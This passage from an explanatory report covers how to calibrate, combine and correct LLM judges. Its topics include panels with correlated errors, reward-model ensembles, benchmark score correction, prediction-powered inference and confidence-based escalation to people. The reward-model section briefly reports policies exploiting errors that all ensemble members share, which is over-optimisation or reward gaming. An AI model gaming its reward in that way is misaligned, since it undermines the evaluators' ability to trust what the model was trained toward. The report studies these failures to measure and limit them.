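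The harm rates are rough because, with 24 test answers, a map can appear harmful or harmless by chance. Their 95 percent intervals run from 18 to 48 percent for Platt scaling from the old task and from 0 to 24 percent for temperature scaling with new labels. The answers came from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current models. For summaries and one set of factual questions, the labels depended on word overlap with a reference, and a small model labeled the borderline cases, which included 65 percent of the summaries.

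The difference in accuracy between the two tasks did not reliably predict harm. Its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that can prove a transferred map is miscalibrated, but in simulations it detected only 13 percent of the bad maps, even with 1,024 labels from each task. Sixteen labels are more useful for fitting a new temperature than for checking a transferred map.

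### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from old labels and unlabelled new data alone. Two new tasks could have identical questions, answers and judge scores, but a 1/4 chance that each answer is correct in the first task and a 3/4 chance in the second. Without new labels, a method can't distinguish the two tasks, so it must report the same confidence q for both. Its error is |q − 1/4| on the first task and |q − 3/4| on the second. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/2 apart, at least one of these errors is 1/4 or more.

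A guarantee therefore requires an assumption that rules out one of the two tasks. One option is *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input is correct stays the same. The old task must also include every kind of input found in the new one. The developer can then weight each old example by

w(x) = frequency of x in the new task / frequency of x in the old task.

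If algebra makes up 80 percent of the old task and 20 percent of the new one, and geometry makes up the rest, each algebra example gets a weight of 0.25 and each geometry example a weight of 4. With the correct weights, the average loss on the old labels equals the expected loss on the new task.

Weighting worked in simulations but made no difference on the real tasks, where Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.362 with or without weights. A simple text classifier could nearly always distinguish the old questions from the new ones, so the two sets overlapped too little for the weights to help.

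The other option is to assume *label shift*, as the base-rate correction for safety classifiers does. Under this assumption, only the share of correct answers changes, so a developer can estimate the new share from unlabelled scores and adjust the odds. On the real tasks, this correction raised (worsened) the average Brier score by 0.023 compared with the raw scores, and it made results worse in 49 percent of transfers.

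## Does a panel of judges give better confidence than one judge?

A developer can ask several judges and treat their agreement as confidence, instead of correcting one judge with human labels. Agreement is stronger evidence when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and all pick the same answer. That answer is right 98.5 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80 percent of the time if they always make the same errors.

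### Adding log-odds

Suppose a judge choosing between answers A and B is right with probability a, whichever answer is better. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by a/(1 − a), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. With independent errors the factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln(odds of A) = ln(prior odds of A) + Σ ± ln(aₖ/(1 − aₖ)),

with a plus for each judge k that picks A and a minus for each that picks B. Li proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that this gives the correct probability for independent judges. For the three judges above, with even prior odds, it gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent.

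Under this rule, a minority of judges can outweigh the majority. If a judge with 90 percent accuracy picks A and two judges with 60 percent accuracy pick B, the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favour of A.

The right way to combine judges' calibrated probabilities depends on whether the judges rely on the same evidence. Suppose three judges each give A a probability of 0.8, and the prior odds are even. If their evidence is independent, adding their log-odds gives the correct combined probability, 0.985. Averaging gives 0.8, which is correct only if they all rely on the same evidence. Each judge's probability already includes the prior odds, so when those odds aren't even, a developer adding the log-odds of K judges must subtract the prior log-odds K − 1 times.

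Partly shared errors fall between independent and fully shared ones. In the table, the three judges make one joint decision with probability ρ and otherwise decide independently, so ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors.

| Error correlation | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 92.5% |
| 0.4 | 88.1% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% |
| 1 | 80% |

Even a modest correlation between judges' errors removes much of the benefit of using a panel. At a correlation of 0.2, a unanimous verdict is wrong about five times as often as it would be if the errors were independent.

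### How often models make the same mistakes

Repeated samples from one model can be treated as a panel, but its members differ only by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people on a graduate course, with 50 answers per question. When at least 80 percent of the full-size GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Across models, prompts and benchmarks, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59.

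Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, too few to rule out chance. The samples are small, and the models were answering questions rather than judging other models' answers.

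Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested verdicts from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They classified 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with the majority view of 100 people as ground truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of *effective votes*:

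effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Nine judges at 0.39 are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 1/0.39, or 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the best member was right 95.5 percent of the time and the panel 92.7 percent, though a developer would need labels to know which judge was best.

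Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning before judging raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

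| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The six models in the two rows above | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The number of effective votes measures the judges' independence rather than their accuracy, so the panel with the most effective votes was not the most accurate. Adding the five weak models to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes and raised majority accuracy slightly. Part of that rise may come from having an odd number of judges, since ties count as wrong and a panel of six can tie but a panel of eleven can't.

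If three judges are each 92 percent accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, their unanimous verdicts are right 95 percent of the time under the simple mixture model behind the first table. If their errors were independent, unanimous verdicts would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Wrong labels probably account for some of the measured correlation. When a benchmark marks the wrong answer as correct, every good judge appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 3 percent of labels are wrong and the judges truly err on 5 percent of pairs, independently. They would then appear to be 92 percent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 percent of labels hardly changed the correlation for their open models, but those models make so many errors that a few wrong labels have little effect. On ChaosNLI, some shared "errors"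 may be reasonable minority readings. Such readings can't explain all of the correlation, because Kohli found only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

### Estimating reliability without labels

The log-odds rule requires each judge's accuracy. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating it from the votes alone:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
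2. For each possible answer, count how often each judge gives it when it is the provisional answer.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability for each item's answer, as in the log-odds rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting by the new probabilities, until the estimates settle.

It can work because independent judges agree with each other more often when they are more accurate. If two judges have accuracies a and b and choose between two answers, then

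2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three judges form three pairs, which give three such equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, pairwise agreement rates of 74, 66 and 62 percent fit accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, assuming the judges are better than chance.

This reasoning fails when judges share errors. Suppose two judges are copies of each other with 70 percent accuracy, and a third, independent judge has 90 percent accuracy. The copies always agree, and each agrees with the third judge 66 percent of the time. Solving the equations gives an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for the copies and 66 percent for the third judge, so the method gives the best judge no weight.

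More judges don't necessarily fix this. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but most of the panel gives the same wrong answer on a fixed share of items. Pooling the judges' answers as if their errors were independent gets those items wrong even with an unlimited number of judges.

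Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote alike. In the fullest version, these terms depend on the true answer, so the pattern of agreement can itself be evidence about that answer. They tested it without labels on six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, independence assumed | Pairwise terms |
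|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These are accuracies, and the main results don't include a calibration measure. The fullest version also needs many items, because six judges form 15 pairs and each pair needs one term for each of the two possible answers. The tests used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task.

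Kohli is more pessimistic about complex ways of combining judges' votes. On the first ChaosNLI set, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items gained only 0.2 points. But Kohli did not test a model with pairwise terms like these, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

### Can weak judges help?

A judge that is right 30 percent of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time. Its weight in the log-odds rule is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, the same size as the other's but negative, so its vote counts for the answer it rejects. Only a judge at exactly 50 percent adds nothing. Li proves that the chance of a wrong pooled verdict is at most

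½ × Π √(1 − (2aₖ − 1)²),

where Π multiplies over the judges. The squared term is 0.16 for both a = 0.3 and a = 0.7.

For example, if two judges with 80 percent accuracy both pick A, the probability that A is correct is 94 percent. If the judge with 30 percent accuracy also picks A, the probability falls to 87 percent, and if it picks B, the probability rises to 97 percent. The verdict is A either way, but dropping the weak judge would discard information that makes the confidence more informative.

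Li also proves that adding a judge can never worsen the expected Brier score or log loss if the probability for every pattern of votes is known. The proof does not assume that the judges are independent. In practice, though, ten judges can produce 1,024 patterns, and a few hundred labels are too few to measure the probability for each. Before reversing a judge's votes, a developer must also be sure that the judge is worse than chance. Fifty labels are enough to distinguish 30 percent accuracy from 50 percent with reasonable confidence, but not 45 percent from 50 percent. Reversing the votes also does harm if the judge turns out to be better than chance on the next task.

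Li's experiments can't support the conclusion that calibrating a whole panel of 38 to 174 judges beats selecting the most accurate few, although the reported results favor the whole panel. On JudgeBench, a simple majority vote was right on 70.4 percent of pairs, and fitting beta calibration to the share of votes raised this to 100 percent. The share of votes alone doesn't show which of the majority's verdicts are wrong. Calibration could still reach 100 percent if the correct answer had the same label in every pair, because the fitted map could output that label every time. Log losses near 0.01 on such hard benchmarks also suggest this explanation. Li doesn't state how the labels were divided between the two positions.

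The results before calibration don't have this problem, since the log-odds rule treats both positions alike. When the judges were assumed to be independent, pooling all 38 gave at least 90 percent confidence on 87 percent of JudgeBench pairs, but only 78 percent of those verdicts were right. Overall, the three most accurate judges were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the full panel. Li's practical advice to remove judges that are reliably worse than chance also departs from the theorem.

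A simpler way to calibrate a panel is to measure how often each size of majority is right. Nine judges choosing between two answers can split in only five ways, from 5–4 to 9–0, so a few hundred labels give a rough estimate of each one's accuracy. The measured accuracy, used as the panel's confidence, reflects the errors the judges share, at least on items similar to the labeled ones.

### Merging critiques and verifier scores

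Votes leave out the judges' reasons. In Tian and colleagues' LLM-as-a-Fuser method, another model reads the question, both answers and each judge's verdict, confidence and explanation, then gives its own verdict and confidence. They tested this method on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs as their individual judges.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge (Qwen3-235B) | 77.4% | 11.8% |
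| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8% |
| Best weighted vote | 81.7% | 8.5% |
| Fuser: Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 6.4% |
| Fuser: o3-mini | 84.9% | 8.2% |
| Fuser: DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| Fuser: GPT-4o | 49.7% | 44.1% |

Qwen3-235B overruled the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them. GPT-4o overruled the majority on 118 pairs and was right on 6, which left GPT-4o exactly as accurate as when it judged alone. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than as a single judge. The choice of fuser therefore matters more than the choice between fusing and voting, and a developer needs labelled examples to choose one. The best result is somewhat inflated, because the best of 12 fusers was selected on the test pairs themselves. The comparison with voting doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the explanations, since the fuser also examines the answers itself.

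Pooling can also help select better answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined judges and reward models of up to 70 billion parameters. Like Dawid and Skene, they estimated each verifier's accuracy largely from patterns of agreement. When they used this method to choose among Llama 3.3 70B's answers, average accuracy was 87.7 percent, similar to that of OpenAI's o3-mini. Such gains depend on the task. In Iyengar's analysis, the combined verifier score did worse than a single judge call on GPQA.

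### Reward-model ensembles

Penalising disagreement between reward models is a common defence against over-optimisation, and the penalty can take two forms. Suppose three models score one reply 3, 3 and 3, and another 6, 5 and 1. The second reply has the higher average, 4 against 3. Under a worst-case rule, each reply gets its lowest score, so the first reply wins, 3 against 1. A softer rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiplier of 0.5, the second reply's score falls to 1.7 and the first reply's stays at 3, so the first reply wins again.

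Coste, Anwar and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that these rules almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it. The tests used a larger reward model as the ground truth, not people.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But policies trained against an ensemble still exploited errors that all its members shared.

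Members trained alike share blind spots because a new seed changes only the random part of training. If the people who labelled the data favoured long or confident replies, every member learns to score such replies too highly. The members then agree, the variance is small and the penalty does nothing. Averaging doesn't help either. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

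σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

which never falls below ρσ², however many members there are.

Later tests support this. Hossain and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen judges that differed only in their seed and measured error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to a panel gained only 0.11 effective votes. Reward models from different developers can also share a bias. All five that Fein and colleagues tested were biased against hedged wrong answers, so even the worst-case rule would favour the confident version.

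## How do judge errors distort benchmark scores, and can the scores be corrected?

A benchmark score is the average of many verdicts, often thousands. Averaging reduces random variation, but systematic error stays in the score, whether the verdicts come from one judge or a panel. Human labels can correct the average without changing individual verdicts, so correcting a score is a different task from recalibrating a judge's confidence.

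### How errors shrink the differences between models

Two rates describe a judge that marks answers right or wrong. *Sensitivity* is its hit rate, the share of right answers it passes, and *specificity* is 1 minus its false-positive rate. If a model's true accuracy is θ, then

raw score = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, meaning it passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones.

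| True accuracy | Raw score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

The raw score is too high for models below 75 percent accuracy and too low for models above it. Every difference in accuracy between two models is multiplied by the Youden index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. A 40-point difference, 20 against 60 percent, therefore appears as 24 points, and a 5-point improvement appears as 3.

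Benchmark scores can be far off even when the judge usually agrees with people. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if a judge agrees with the ground truth on a share r of answers, the raw score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 90 percent agreement, one model's score could be 10 points too high and another's 10 points too low, so only a gap of more than 20 points would show which model is better.

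### When rankings reverse

If J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the raw scores rank the models correctly. If the error rates differ between models, the ranking can be wrong.

Dorner and colleagues prove this for a judge that answers yes-or-no questions itself and passes any answer that matches its own. For example, the judge might answer 80 percent of the questions correctly, and the models it evaluates might get all of those and some others right.

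| Model's true accuracy | Model and judge both right | Model and judge both wrong | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 15% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The model loses a point for every question on which it is right and the judge is wrong, so the raw ranking is the exact reverse of the true one. Real models don't overlap this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder distortion on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they graded the ten leading models of July 2024 against Llama-3-70B's answers, which were right 79 percent of the time, instead of the correct answers, the ranking changed substantially.

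Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two judges reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and Gemma 4 31B scored it 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

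### The sensitivity–specificity correction

The formula for the raw score rearranges to

raw score = (1 − specificity) + J × θ.

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

true accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the judge above, a raw score of 66 percent becomes (0.66 − 0.30)/0.6 = 60 percent, and 42 percent becomes 20 percent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

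The same idea works for scales with more than two ratings, but the developer must estimate how often the judge gives each rating for each true rating. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 papers and six grades, the judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when only 250 deserved it. The correction lowered the count to 265. With six grades, the developer must estimate 36 rates, so rare grades need extra labels.

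### The confidence interval

In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates from human labels, and a confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both. If the judge marks n answers, and people label m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones that the judge has also marked, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

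where p is the raw score, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the human labels. Dividing by J² makes all three larger, and for a judge with J = 0.2 it multiplies them by 25.

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 60 percent, the judge marks 1,000 answers, and people label 200 others, marking 120 right and 80 wrong. The 95 percent interval for the corrected score is 60 ± 9.9 points. An interval based only on the raw verdicts would be 66 ± 2.9, which is much narrower but excludes the true value. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge would narrow the corrected interval only to ± 8.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

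Counting the right answers among the 200 labelled ones, without the judge, gives ± 6.8, so the correction is worse here than using no judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of judge verdicts is unlimited, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to beat human labels alone. When both are 0.9, it does so for models with a true accuracy between 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

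Dividing the labels well between right and wrong answers can narrow the interval. When most of a model's answers are wrong, the judge's treatment of wrong answers matters most, so specificity deserves more of the labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling at least ten answers of each kind first, then choosing

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

For the judge above and a raw score of 42 percent, the rule divides 200 labels into 141 wrong answers and 59 right ones. With unlimited verdicts, this gives an interval of ± 10.4 points, compared with ± 12.1 for an equal split. But the rule is an approximation for very accurate judges, and a random sample of this model's answers, with about 160 wrong and 40 right, would give a slightly narrower interval of ± 10.0. The split is also hard to choose in practice, because nobody knows which answers are right until they are labelled.

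In 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of accuracy, the corrected 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Except at a few levels, intervals based on raw verdicts almost never did. Lee and colleagues then estimated the win rates of six older models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

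### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the raw score without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = judge's average on the test answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers.

If the judge passes 66 percent of the test answers, and people's pass rate on the labelled sample is 6 points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 60 percent. This method doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge can't inflate the uncertainty in the same way.

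If people and the judge disagree often, the estimate can still be less precise than human labels alone. A tuned version, known as PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the test answers − judge's average on the labelled answers).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, and is about 0.53 in the running example. The table compares the methods for that example, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels.

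| Method | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 66 ± 2.9 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 60 ± 9.9 |
| Human labels alone | 60 ± 6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60 ± 6.5 |
| Tuned version | 60 ± 5.6 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the sensitivity–specificity correction for any imperfect judge with a positive J, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance possible in this setting, as does maximum likelihood, which estimates the model's accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained form of maximum likelihood,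 which can also allow the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10 percent of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, as human labels. The 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for the sensitivity–specificity correction, 35 to 44 for prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for its tuned version. The usual formula gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide from those human labels alone, so the judges seem to have added nothing. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46. The three true win rates were between 45 and 52 percent, too close for even the narrowest intervals to separate.

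### Reusing labels for another model

The older correction has the advantage that it can reuse labels. It assumes label shift, which means the share of right answers can differ between the labelled set and the test set, but the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers must each stay the same. Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same in both sets, and this average usually changes with the accuracy of the model being graded.

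For example, a team might estimate the judge's error by reusing labels from an old model that was right 30 percent of the time. The judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, passes 48 percent of that model's answers, which overstates its accuracy by 18 points. A new model with a true accuracy of 60 percent gets a raw score of 66 percent. Subtracting 18 points from that score gives 48 percent, while the sensitivity–specificity correction gives the correct 60 percent.

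That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates are different on the new model's answers. If the judge passes 40 percent of the new model's wrong answers instead of 30, the raw score rises from 66 to 70, and the corrected score from 60 to 67. The correction divides the 4-point error by J, so with J = 0.2 the error would be 20 points. Labeling a random sample of the new model's answers avoids the problem, and prediction-powered inference is then unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.

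Fiedler compared these options on MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Sensitivity–specificity, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
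| Sensitivity–specificity, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Sharing labels between the two models made the raw error worse in both subjects. In biology, tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and the interval narrowly excluded the true value. Since the method is unbiased, an unrepresentative set of labels may explain this result.

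Fiedler recommends publishing judge-based scores with J for each model and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. In biology, these figures clearly showed that the models shouldn't share a correction. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still produced a wrong result with high confidence. A team therefore needs some labels for each new model just to check whether it can reuse labels from earlier models.

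### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels. The exact conditions are:

- The ground truth and the judge's verdict are both yes-or-no.
- The labelled answers are a random sample of the evaluated model's answers, and the judge's other verdicts are independent of them.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the questions.
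- The judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

With enough verdicts from a judge, n labels can be as informative as up to n/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Under the last condition, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

For example, suppose a model's answers and the judge's verdicts are each right 95 percent of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all the wrong answers, which are 5 percent of the total, and its only mistakes are rejections of right answers. It then rejects 10 percent of the answers, and a person still has to find out which half of those are right. The gain is a factor of 1.9.

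A judge that is better than the model can exceed the limit, but often doesn't. In the running example, the judge is right 82 percent of the time and the model 60 percent, yet the gain is only 1.6. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε. Saving 90 percent of the labels therefore requires a judge that errs at most a fifth as often as the model.

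In tests on MMLU with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat. With probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, it slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, but not for stronger models. For probabilities, the proof covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

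The limit doesn't apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since a judge can then be more accurate than the model. It also assumes that every answer is equally likely to be labeled, so choosing which answers to label could beat the limit. But sampling separately from groups of similar questions rarely gained more than a factor of two for leading models. The proof also doesn't cover labels from other models, but using them requires the judge's error rates to stay the same.

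### Regression across many models and judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), an AICET study from Singapore of feedback on faulty Python programs, relies on this kind of reuse. The 14 models that wrote the feedback also served as judges, and each judged every model's work, including its own. Most accepted more than 96 percent of valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of invalid feedback. A judge with rates of 0.96 and 0.25 has a J of 0.21. Among the six models whose feedback people checked, the share found valid ranged from 86.5 percent for the worst to 95.4 percent for the best. Such a judge would shrink that difference from about 9 points to about 2.

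Voting helped only partly, since all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A simple majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected cut the largest error to 2.8 points.

The regression instead fits the formula for the raw score to every pair of models at once. If gᵢ is the share of model i's feedback that is valid, judge j should pass a share

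gᵢ × sensitivityⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × (1 − specificityⱼ).

This gives 196 observed pass rates for 42 unknowns, but the pass rates alone don't determine a unique solution, because shifting or stretching all the gᵢ and adjusting the judges' rates to match would fit equally well. Without labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points on average. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the human labels, with the most weight on specificity. With labels for one model's feedback, the regression matched the best panel, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. Labelling the feedback of five models took about 200 hours of work, but scoring a new model after that requires only the judges' verdicts and no further human labels.

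The advantage over the panel may be smaller than it appears from these figures. The 1.2 points is an average error over six tests, each with one model held out, while the panel's 2.8 points is its largest error across the six models. The models also had similar scores, with five of the six between 92.8 and 95.4 percent. Predicting each model's score as the average of the other five, without any judges, would be off by 2.3 points on average. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's error rates may depend on which model wrote the feedback, and Fiedler later found this in biology.

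## When should a judge pass a case to a person or a stronger model?

Some decisions, such as whether to remove a message, depend on a single verdict rather than an average score. In *selective judging*, the judge decides only the cases where its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. Raising the threshold usually increases agreement with people but reduces *coverage*, the share of cases the judge decides itself.

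Using confidence to choose which cases to pass on works only if confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 percent of 1,000 cases, and each reports high confidence on 500, medium on 300 and low on 200. The first judge is right on 95 percent of its high-confidence cases, 75 percent of its medium-confidence cases and 50 percent of its low-confidence cases. The second is right on 80 percent of each group, so its low-confidence verdicts are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

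| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | First judge right | Second judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| High and medium confidence | 80% | 87.5% | 80% |
| High confidence only | 50% | 95% | 80% |

Even the first judge's confidence doesn't show which threshold gives 95 percent agreement. A team needs cases labelled by people to find that threshold, and a rate measured on those cases is only an estimate. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 15 percent. To be 90 percent sure that the true error rate is below 10 percent, the team can allow only 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, or about 40 in 500.

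### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a procedure on this idea for judges that choose between two replies. If several people rated a pair, their majority choice is the ground truth.

The confidence comes from *simulated annotators*. The judge's prompt contains five comparisons labelled with one person's choices, and the judge predicts what that person would choose on a new pair. It does this for five people, and its confidence is the average of the five probabilities. If the probabilities for reply A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.7. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this cut the ECE from 0.217 for ordinary token probabilities to 0.095, and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. Examples with random labels did almost as well, with an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.71, so most of the gain came from averaging over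 different prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

The threshold comes from a labelled calibration set, usually of 500 pairs:

1. Choose a target error rate α, such as 10 percent, and an acceptable chance δ of missing it, also 10 percent in the experiments.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Count the accepted verdicts n and the errors among them.
3. Find the highest true error rate that would still give so few errors with probability δ or more. This is the upper bound.
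4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

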